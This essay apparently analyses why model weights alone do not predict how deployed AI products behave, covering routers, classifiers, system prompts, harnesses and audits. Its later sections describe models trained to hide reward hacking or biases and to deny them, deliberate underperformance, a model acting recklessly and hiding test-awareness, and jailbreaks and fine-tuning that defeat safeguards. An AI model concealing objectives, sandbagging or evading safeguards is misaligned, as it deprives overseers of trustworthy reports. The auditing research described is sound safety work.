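OpenAI had been through a smaller version of this dispute nine months earlier, in September 2025. ChatGPT users reacted strongly to changes in the answers they got from GPT-4o, a model many had become attached to. The Decoder reports that some of them identified a stricter model, "gpt-5-chat-safety", answering in its place. In one user's tests, harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. A second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", seemed to handle requests that might concern something illegal.

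OpenAI confirmed the switching in outline in a post by Nick Turley, quoted in Willison (2025), but Turley did not mention either model name that users had found. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced similar switching for moments of "acute distress", a much smaller category than the "sensitive and emotional topics" in Turley's post. Users who had read that announcement would still have been surprised when a mildly personal message triggered a switch.

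A router is easier to detect than the hidden safeguard in Anthropic's original design for Fable 5 would have been. A router switches the user to a different model with a different name. OpenAI didn't tell users when this happened, but ChatGPT would name the substitute model if asked. Fable 5 would also have given its correct name, but that would not have revealed the safeguard.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays WIRED's report that OpenAI removed the model router for free users and subscribers to its $5 plan four months after launching GPT-5. This change covered most users, who now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose a reasoning model. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the router raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. Reasoning models are slow and expensive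 to run, and according to WIRED's source, the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. OpenAI cited feedback that free and $5-plan users preferred the standard chat experience.

The change also removed the routing of messages that showed signs of psychological distress, though Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. It was again relying on the model's weights, rather than a separate product layer, to handle these messages. That may be a good trade, since a model that handles distress well doesn't need a router. But the people affected would have had to read the news to learn that the extra layer was gone.

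OpenAI repeated the pattern with its coding agent, Codex. In February 2026, a paying user noticed that the tool had become slower and had a "very different feeling". The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering requests meant for GPT-5.3-Codex (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, Hacker News, 2026). A check for suspicious cybersecurity activity had caused the switch. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes the company as planning to add notices "in all of our Codex surfaces" to tell users when it reroutes them, but it had started rerouting before the notices were ready.

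By the end of April, OpenAI had introduced the notices. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes a message inside the product and a field in the response data that names the model. It also reports that after repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all requests from an account until the user went through its Trusted Access programme or the restriction lifted. Both companies had moved from unannounced changes to notices, Anthropic in two days under heavy criticism and OpenAI over a couple of months.

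### Fallbacks, false positives and controls in late 2026

Anthropic kept the paired arrangement for its next models. It released Fable 5.1 to the public in September but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It has also extended automatic switching to its Opus models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and the equivalent page for Fable give the following rules.

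| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier language model development | Falls back to an Opus model | Falls back to Opus 5 | No classifier |
| Extracting the model's reasoning (distillation) | Falls back to an Opus model | Blocks the request | Blocks the request |

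The substitute has its own safeguards, so a cybersecurity request can fail on Fable 5, move to Opus 4.8 and fail again.

False positives were worst in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including questions about symptoms and lab results, because it wanted to release the model without waiting for a more precise classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company narrowed the classifier. Staff rewrote its "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in detail. They consulted experts, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

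That figure measures the drop in the number of switches, not the share of remaining switches that are mistakes, though most of the switches that disappeared were presumably false positives. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a switch, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

Cybersecurity has proved harder. Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates even though the model can help with routine security tasks. At OpenAI, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* counts dozens of complaints from developers whose legitimate work had triggered the classifier. Like the 0.03% figure, Anthropic's overall fallback rate of under 5% of sessions hides large differences between users. Someone who writes security software may trigger the classifier every day.

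Users can turn off automatic switching but not the classifier itself. If a classifier for biology, distillation or frontier model development blocks a request before any output, Anthropic still charges the customer. The company says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It had first tried to prevent probing through secrecy. Users can now see the boundary, but each attempt to find it costs money. Refusals for cybersecurity are free if they arrive before any output. Anthropic charges for refusals where its false-positive rates are lowest, which implies that it knows the cyber classifier makes more mistakes.

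The classifiers also reduce privacy. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days to run Fable's safety checks, and for up to two years if it flags a violation. Microsoft restricted internal use of the model for this reason, while other Claude models ran there under agreements not to retain data.

The model that answers a request can now also depend on which account sent it. Anthropic considers what it calls "account trust signals" as it refines the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5. It also runs verification programmes for security professionals and life-science organisations, whose members get fewer restrictions. OpenAI has its own Trusted Access programme, and its developer documentation describes action against an organisation when suspicious activity in its traffic passes a threshold.

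## The same weights under different prompts, tools and hosts

Anthropic sold one set of weights as both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which made it possible to see what its classifiers change. Researchers can run similar comparisons for system prompts and scaffolding, because anyone with API access can supply their own. Comparing a company's app with its API is harder, since an outsider can't confirm that both run the same weights.

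### Telling a model who it is talking to

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model treats a fact about the user differently when it comes from the system prompt rather than the user's message. The study used six models from 2024, one large and one small from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For example, either the system prompt told the model that it was talking to a socialist, or the user's message said "I am a socialist". The model then wrote 200 words about each of 50 groups of people, and the study repeated this for users from each of the 50 groups.

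A separate program scored every description for negative sentiment. For each group described, the researchers subtracted the lowest score any audience got from the highest, and then averaged the results:

bias = average over described groups of (highest negativity − lowest negativity)

A model that describes centrists the same way to everyone has a bias score of zero for centrists. Identifying the audience in the system prompt instead of the user's message raised the score by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. The small models' scores changed less, and GPT-4o mini's barely changed (−0.003). Sonnet accused centrists of propping up economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from both sides, when the user's own message gave the same information.

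However, the two versions also differed in wording. Only the system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could account for much of the effect, and it would also explain why some models wrote as if they belonged to the group themselves. A fair test of position would use identical wording in both places. The experiment is better evidence that a line or two the user never sees can turn a neutral description into a partisan one.

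The researchers also had the models rank four candidates for scarce resources in 40 scenarios, with and without information about the user. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, this information changed the rankings more when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. In one scenario about organ transplants, the system prompt told Gemini 1.5 Pro that the user was Black. Gemini answered in an imitation of Black American speech and ranked patient C ahead of patient B. When the user's message gave the same information, Gemini answered in standard English and ranked B ahead of C. A user would notice the dialect but couldn't tell that the ranking had changed.

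### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

Instructions can also change what a model discloses about itself. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested six text models by asking whether they were human or AI. Four were open-weight models from Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and the other two were GPT-4o and EVI (from the voice-AI company Hume). The study combined 20 wordings of the question with 35 system prompts and ran each combination ten times, for 7,000 answers per model.

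Under a plain "helpful assistant" prompt, every model except EVI said it was an AI almost every time. When the prompt gave the model a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. Telling the model to stay in character lowered the rate further. When the prompt forbade the model to say it was an AI, each of the six said so less than 1.5% of the time.

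Gausen and colleagues counted evasive answers as failures, so a rate under 50% doesn't mean that a model usually claimed to be human. They also asked only in English and only once per conversation, and a persistent user might get an honest answer more often. But these limits can't explain a drop from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

The researchers then tried to fix this by putting "Always disclose you are AI when asked" ahead of the other instructions. Models under the ban still disclosed less than 25% of the time. An operator therefore can't count on an honesty rule if another line in the prompt contradicts it. A person who downloaded one of the open-weight models and asked it plainly whether it was an AI would get an honest answer almost every time, but they would learn very little from it about a companion app built on the same weights.

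### A prompt that repaired a safety problem

The system card for Fable 5 describes a test in which the hidden prompt made the model safer. A Claude model played a user at risk of suicide or self-harm over many turns, following a persona and tactics that Anthropic's policy staff had written. A conversation counted as appropriate only if the tested model behaved well throughout.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
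|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |

Fable's classifiers probably had little to do with its improvement. Mythos 5, which runs without them, scored 54% on the API, about the same as Fable's 58%. If the margins are 95% intervals, the Fable figures come from only about 50 conversations, but the gap between 58% and 96% is too wide to be due to chance.

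Before the launch, Anthropic rewrote the prompt to correct three faults. The model had been naming diagnoses that the user had not mentioned and suggesting substitutes for self-harm, although clinicians disagree about whether to recommend them. It had also sometimes endorsed a user's reluctance to seek professional help. Anthropic reports that the new prompt made the first two faults rarer and partly reduced the third. Because the company wrote the new instructions after finding these faults in its own tests, the 96% may overstate how well the prompt works in conversations unlike those tests.

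The prompt made Fable slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, with its refusal rate rising from zero on the API to 0.45% on claude.ai. Models also don't always score better in the app. In long conversations testing child safety, Fable 5's score rose from 88% on the API to 96% in the app, but Sonnet 4.6's fell from 92% (±3) to 85% (±4), and the card gives no reason.

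A company that builds a companion app on Fable's API and writes no safety instructions starts from roughly the 58% figure. Anthropic advises such developers to add comparable safeguards, but users can't see whether a developer has done so.

### One model in several harnesses

Scaffolding affects what a model can do more than its style. When a developer reports the share of programming tasks a model solves, the score reflects both the model and its harness. Studies that run the same model in different harnesses find differences in scores that range from trivial to very large.

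*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, such as cleaning sales data and reporting the result. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in one harness and 25.9 in another. In some of its failed runs, it recovered from a tool error but then didn't do the task. The study ran each combination only once, and seven noisy scores would differ somewhat even if the harnesses were equally good, so the smallest gaps may be partly chance.

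*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in each of four harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and the independent agent Pi. It repeated every task four times, which makes the gaps it reports more convincing. The table gives the highest and lowest results for some of these models, alongside other published comparisons.

| Model | Test | Harnesses | Lowest score | Highest score | Source |
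|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | LOCA-Bench (long planning tasks) | 4 | 12.7 | 87.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.7 | ClawMark (office work over several days) | 4 | 11.9 | 70.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MiniMax M3 | SWE-bench-45 (software repairs) | 4 | 30.6 | 62.8 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | SWE-bench-45 | 4 | 31.1 | 36.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.7 | VitaBench (customer services) | 4 | 40.3 | 44.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
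| GPT-5.6 Sol | Harness-Bench | 7 | 66.5 | 73.1 | Yao and colleagues |

No harness was best at everything. With Codex, MiniMax M3 scored 87.0 on LOCA-Bench but 30.6 on software repairs. Changing the harness could also reverse a ranking. On the repairs, DeepSeek beat MiniMax inside Codex but lost to it by 30 points inside another harness, OpenCode.

The cause of a gap in scores can be hard to find. Kimi K2.7 scored about 12 on ClawMark in both Pi and Codex. A company that monitored only for crashes would have missed the problem, because at least 99% of those runs ended normally and produced something to grade. In 40.5% of the Pi runs, the model's reasoning stated an intention to act, but the response then contained no tool call and no text. Those runs scored less than 1.3 points below the rest, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

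Frontier models from the big American companies seem less sensitive, though not immune. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Researchers often present gains of 2 to 4 points between models as real progress. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, reports differences of 20 points or more for Opus 4.6 on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, but those entries come from different organisations, which may have changed other settings too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found swings of up to 27 points on a customer-service test, but the test had only 15 tasks, so the largest swing was a difference of four tasks.

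By contrast, removing tools from Claude Code hardly affected Claude Opus 5's performance in the experiment described earlier, which paired a strong model with its own developer's harness. Yao and colleagues likewise found that, across their ten models, the choice of harness had less effect on models with higher average scores. The very large gaps probably come from a poor match between model and harness rather than from one harness being much better than another.

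These differences also limit what leaderboards can establish. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks and estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks what it tests, from 0 (pure noise) to 1. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model in a particular scaffold, scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Their formula for models is, in slightly simplified notation:

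reliability = *V* / (*V* + *T*/tasks + *S*/scaffolds + *E*/(tasks × scaffolds))

*V* is how much the models really differ. *T* is how much a model's lead depends on the task, *S* is how much it depends on the scaffold, and *E* is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks the error terms for *T* and *E*, but not the one for *S*, which is divided only by the number of scaffolds. If *S* is as large as *V* and a benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't rise above 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, with any number of tasks. In the real data, infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.1. *S* is a rough estimate because six of the nine benchmarks in the main dataset had only two scaffolds.

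### The spring when Claude Code got worse

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that Claude had become forgetful, repetitive or less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

| In force | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Faster answers, somewhat less intelligent |
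| 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted earlier reasoning at every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| 16 to 20 April | A line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

The API was unaffected, so programmers who sent requests directly to the same model would not have met these faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the reported symptoms varied so much because each change reached different users at different times. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were justified but that the models had not caused the problems. Only Anthropic could see enough to give this account, but it is more credible because it gives specific dates and version numbers and describes mistakes that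 reflect badly on the company.

The company had trouble finding the faults even with full access. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the length limit. The 3% drop appeared only when engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from staff, who needed more than a week to trace it. An outsider who could see only the answers would have had little chance of finding the faults.

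The timing also spoiled comparisons between models. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the same day it added the length limit, so anyone who tried the new model in Claude Code during its first four days was judging the new weights and a faulty instruction together.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses Anthropic of silently degrading the product for seven weeks while users blamed themselves. This is partly unfair, because a message inside Claude Code had explained the change to the default effort setting, and most users kept the new default. The complaint is reasonable for the bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April but did not explain until 23 April.

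### DeepSeek on its own servers and on yours

Anyone can run an open-weight model without the company's layers and see how it behaves. The best-studied case is how R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answers questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

DeepSeek's own services add filters. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), software on DeepSeek's servers monitors questions and answers in the official app, and interrupts or overwrites replies about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. The API had its own check. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent it 646 sensitive prompts in February and March 2025, and for some of them the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". These checks belong to the gate *G*, and are absent when someone runs the weights on their own computer.

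Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that much of the censorship persists in the copy of R1 that people download. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors, mostly from Reddit and Twitter. To exclude ordinary safety refusals, they first threw out prompts that any of three American models flagged as harmful. An older collection of prompts about the Chinese Communist Party shows why this step mattered. OpenAI's o3-mini also refused about 83% of them, because many asked for something dangerous.

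R1 gives a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of the collected cases and refuses to answer in the other 2.7%. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replies that Taiwan has always been part of China. In both kinds of case it skips the reasoning it normally writes out first, so a user at home can often recognise a trained-in political answer by the missing reasoning.

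The 10,030 prompts include only those that triggered censorship, so they don't show how often R1 censors political questions in general. The researchers also didn't count the prompts that the app blocks but the local model answers, so it's unclear how much of the censorship comes from filters and how much from the weights. All of this evidence concerns R1, and DeepSeek has since moved to its V4 models, which may behave differently.

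Training put this behaviour into the weights, and further training can remove it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes versions of R1 that independent groups fine-tuned on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and others from which they removed the parameters most associated with censorship. Both kinds refuse less and keep most of R1's ability. Nobody outside a closed model's developer could make these changes to it, or even establish which of its refusals come from the weights.

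### The app against the API

Most academic tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use the API, while most people use the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the two for seven models between March and May 2026. They sent each question to the app and to the closest matching API model within seconds of each other, five times over, with memory and tools turned off. (Gemini's web search has no off switch, so they asked it not to search.)

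The API's answers were correct 3.4 percentage points more often on average and were slightly more consistent. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. But the 858 general-knowledge and reasoning questions were picked from 28,659 because they were especially informative about ability, so the gap may be smaller on everyday questions.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding system prompts that people had circulated online and, for some models and tests, changing the randomness and reasoning settings. Some answers changed, but the gap didn't reliably close. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, as leaked prompts often are, or the app may have been running slightly different weights. The companies don't disclose which. The result is evidence against assuming that an API model with a leaked prompt is equivalent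 to the product.

The gap can be much larger when the test concerns behaviour. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. They ran every scenario with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the app and through the API, and two research assistants graded each reply. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. The app version also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often, mostly because the API version so rarely did. For GPT-5, the gap was smaller and the app version behaved worse.

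OpenAI offered those API models so that developers could test what the app was running, and the researchers assumed that the weights were the same. But when they retested one API model under the same name two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. Some of the gap between app and API may therefore come from different weights. The graders agreed only moderately with each other, but the main findings were the same whichever grader the researchers used.

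*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and found lower hostility scores through the API than in the apps, which surprised the researchers. It isn't clear what a questionnaire designed for people measures in a chatbot, but this difference runs opposite to the GPT-4o results and Fable 5's self-harm results, where the app did better. A test through the API therefore doesn't show whether the app will behave better or worse.

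### Where training outweighs instructions

These effects are easier to compare as odds than as percentages, because a behaviour already at 97% has little room to rise. The claude.ai prompt multiplied the odds of handling a long self-harm conversation well by about 17 for Fable 5, a little under 4 for Opus 4.8 and about 1.6 for Sonnet 4.6. Moving MiniMax M3 from its worst harness to its best multiplied its odds of completing a software repair by about 4, and moving Opus 4.5 into Claude Code multiplied its odds by about 1.5. Instructing a model to hide that it is an AI cut the odds of an honest answer by a factor of thousands in most of the models tested.

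The largest of these effects came from telling a model how to present itself, which a model can easily do in more than one way. A bad harness can keep a model from using an ability it has, but it is harder for any layer to add an ability that the model didn't gain in training. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview finished between 31% and 36% of the software repairs in all four harnesses, including the one in which MiniMax M3 finished 63%.

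Trained-in habits can also survive a change of layers yet give way in the right context. R1's political answers persist when the user replaces everything around the weights, but Naseh and colleagues got past them in about 98% of cases with a jailbreak, which doesn't change the weights. Someone who simply asked a question would not have supplied such a jailbreak.

The clearest failure of an instruction is in Fable 5's self-harm tests. The model sometimes agreed with a user that self-harm was an effective way to cope. Anthropic wrote an instruction against this, but reports that it had less effect than the new prompt had on the other faults. The company is considering a fix in training for future models. A tester who had only Fable's weights would have found a fault that was also present in the app.

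## What inspecting weights reveals and what it misses

The same tester would have overestimated two other self-harm faults, because Anthropic's new prompt made them rarer in the app. Weights can be a good guide to one fault and a poor guide to the next. The general argument for why this happens has three premises:

1. A product's behaviour depends on more than its model's weights.
2. Nobody can work out the other parts from the weights.
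3. Giving outsiders the weights does not give them the other parts.

If all three are true, an outsider who has only the weights can't reliably predict or explain what the product's users will get.

### Testing the premises

The first premise has the most evidence, including Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5, without product layers, refused 0.03% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, while Fable 5 refused 0.49% in claude.ai, about 16 times as many. The layers also roughly halved the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, from 2.9% to 1.5%. They made almost no difference to software repairs, so how much they matter depends on what the outsider wants to know.

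Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so any test of those weights gives the same result for both and can't show which classifiers a particular user is behind. Weights do contain clues about the layers around them. A model has learned the format of its tool calls, and it may have seen leaked prompts for older models in training. But Anthropic notes that its prompts and classifiers vary between products and change on a different schedule from its models. Weights finished in June can't contain a line added to the prompt in November.

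The third premise holds only because companies rarely choose to hand over the prompts, classifiers and code along with the weights. DeepSeek released R1's weights without the filters it runs on its own servers, and the Claude Code leak gave outsiders the scaffolding without the weights.

So the argument holds, at least in the weak sense that something is always missing. The serious objections accept this and dispute how much.

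### Running the weights under any prompt

An inspector who has the weights can run them under any prompt, including whichever one the company is using. The hidden prompt is then just one candidate among many, and the model's behaviour in the product has to fall within the range that all the candidates produce. For a given kind of harm, the limit of that range is:

worst case = maximum, over all contexts *c*, of P(harmful answer | *c*)

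Nobody can find this maximum by trying every context, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ contexts of just 100 tokens. Each test can raise the inspector's estimate of the worst case, but the inspector can't prove that the estimate is high enough by collecting safe answers.

Having the weights makes the search for harmful contexts more efficient. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains that an auditor with the weights can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, and use them to search systematically instead of guessing. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open-weight model and trying the results on the closed models.

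An inspector learns little about what users see from the range of text a model could write, because a model will usually repeat almost any sentence if someone tells it to. The range is more informative about abilities. For example, no prompt is likely to make Opus 4.8 as good at browser exploits as Mythos 5.

Testing the model without its product layers is also the right approach for judging the risk of stolen weights, because a thief would not be bound by those layers. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by theft. A thief could also fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training, so an inspector assessing the worst case has to try fine-tuning as well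 as prompts.

Even a perfect search of a model's weights would miss some of the product's behavior, because when a classifier routes a conversation to a fallback model, part of the reply comes from different weights.

### Rules in the weights and weights in the filters

Some instructions are in the weights, including those behind R1's political answers and much of OpenAI's Model Spec. For these rules, the weights are a better source than the prompt. This narrows the argument but doesn't refute it, because a company can still add other rules without changing the weights.

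Another objection is that classifiers have weights too, so they can also be inspected. An inspector who had Fable's probe, second-stage classifier and main model could rebuild much of the gate *G*, but would still need the threshold, the rules for what happens after a flag and whatever the company knows about the account. Also, people who discuss releasing or inspecting "the weights" usually mean those of the main model.

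The objection I would expect from an engineer is that prompts work only as far as the weights obey them.

 

Weights alone don't show how a deployed product behaves, and neither do prompts alone. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic added a rule to the default prompt against giving doses, timing or combinations for illegal drugs, even when the user presents the request as harm reduction. Anthropic reports a significant improvement in claude.ai and still wants to train the distinction into future models. Someone with only the weights would find that the model gives this information and might assume that it does so in the app too, while someone with only the prompt would know the rule but not how well it works.

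### Audits of models trained to hide something

A model may have learned an objective in training that doesn't appear in any prompt, classifier or harness. The best-known test of whether auditors can find such an objective is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers) and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model and four teams. In a similar test by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

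In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

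An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
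| Supplying the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without that help, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

Tools that read or changed the activations did worse than these three. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stricter training. Honesty steering did the most damage because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults.

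In this experiment, running the weights in unusual ways helped more than looking inside them. The most successful techniques needed control over the conversation format, which a chat app doesn't offer. The app normally marks whose turn it is and has the model write only the assistant's part. Someone who runs the weights can leave out those marks or have the model write the user's part instead. The agent used this method to find the bias towards Anthropic's researchers, which none of the activation tools helped it find. It had the model write messages from imaginary users who claimed to work at Anthropic, then tested how the model treated them.

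The agent also had help from a system prompt that named each model PRISM-4, the name in its training documents. An inspector with the weights but not that name might have seen less of the behaviour. Similarly, Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions only when it was given the name "Grok".

The success rates may not carry over to real audits. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a current agent would probably do better. But narrow training of this kind leaves unusually clear traces, so an objective that emerged gradually over a long training run could be harder to find.

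Access to the training data would have made the task much easier, since the behaviour is described in the documents or demonstrated in the conversations. Activations can reveal things that neither the training data nor the model's answers show. When Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions for a user, Anthropic found signs in its activations that it represented those actions as transgressive. Anthropic also found that the model was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. This matters to outside testers because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users.

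### How much of a model researchers can read

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

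Anthropic's reason is partly urgency, because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may catch less. Translating activations into text has been more successful than trying to explain models fully. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

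Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one of these translators. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation *h* into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

*h* → description → *ĥ*

Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, but the researchers found that descriptions became more informative as training went on. In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the alternatives and could succeed without seeing the training data. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases where the model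 identified a situation as a test without saying so.

The descriptions can include a user's occupation or gender when the context implies it. They would presumably reflect a hidden system prompt too, but only if someone ran the translator on the live product, because an inspector running a private copy of the weights would be supplying the prompt.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more optimistic about reading networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons (the individual units of a network) in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many in the field had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, after finding one in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames ordinary design problems in that model. The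 companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they fire.

Replying in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the work but points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether it applies to the labs' unpublished designs. The blogger also cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its average error by only 2.9%. That average offers an auditor limited reassurance, because a behaviour that appears in one conversation out of ten thousand hardly affects it.

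If Goodfire is right, inspectors will get much better at finding objectives that a model learned in training. But they would still be examining only *f*, and even a perfect label for every neuron would not reveal the system prompt.

### Whether the weights are the ones in use

An inspector also has to know that the file is the right one. A checksum can show that two files match, but not which file a company's servers load or what the software adds while the model runs. *AuditBench*, for example, made each model by adding two adapters to Llama 3.3, one for the hidden behaviour and one for the training against confession. An inspector who received only the original Llama file could confirm its checksum and study it for months without finding the preference for Russia, because the adapters add it.

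This is a practical worry, because the first version of Fable 5's card, which Willison quotes, listed adapters and steering vectors among the methods for its silent safeguard. An inspector could send the same text to the company's service and to the inspector's copy and compare the answers, but they would not match exactly even if the company were honest, because the inspector doesn't know what text the service adds and answers vary at random.

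Rare changes are harder still to catch. Anthropic expected its silent safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic. If an inspector sent *N* requests that resembled ordinary traffic, the chance of including at least one affected request would be:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.0003)ᴺ

An inspector's chance of receiving at least one weakened answer reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests, but the inspector would still have to recognise it. Questions about training infrastructure would have triggered the safeguard much sooner, but an inspector would have needed a reason to ask them. If a company applied an adapter only to certain accounts, no number of requests from another account would reveal it.

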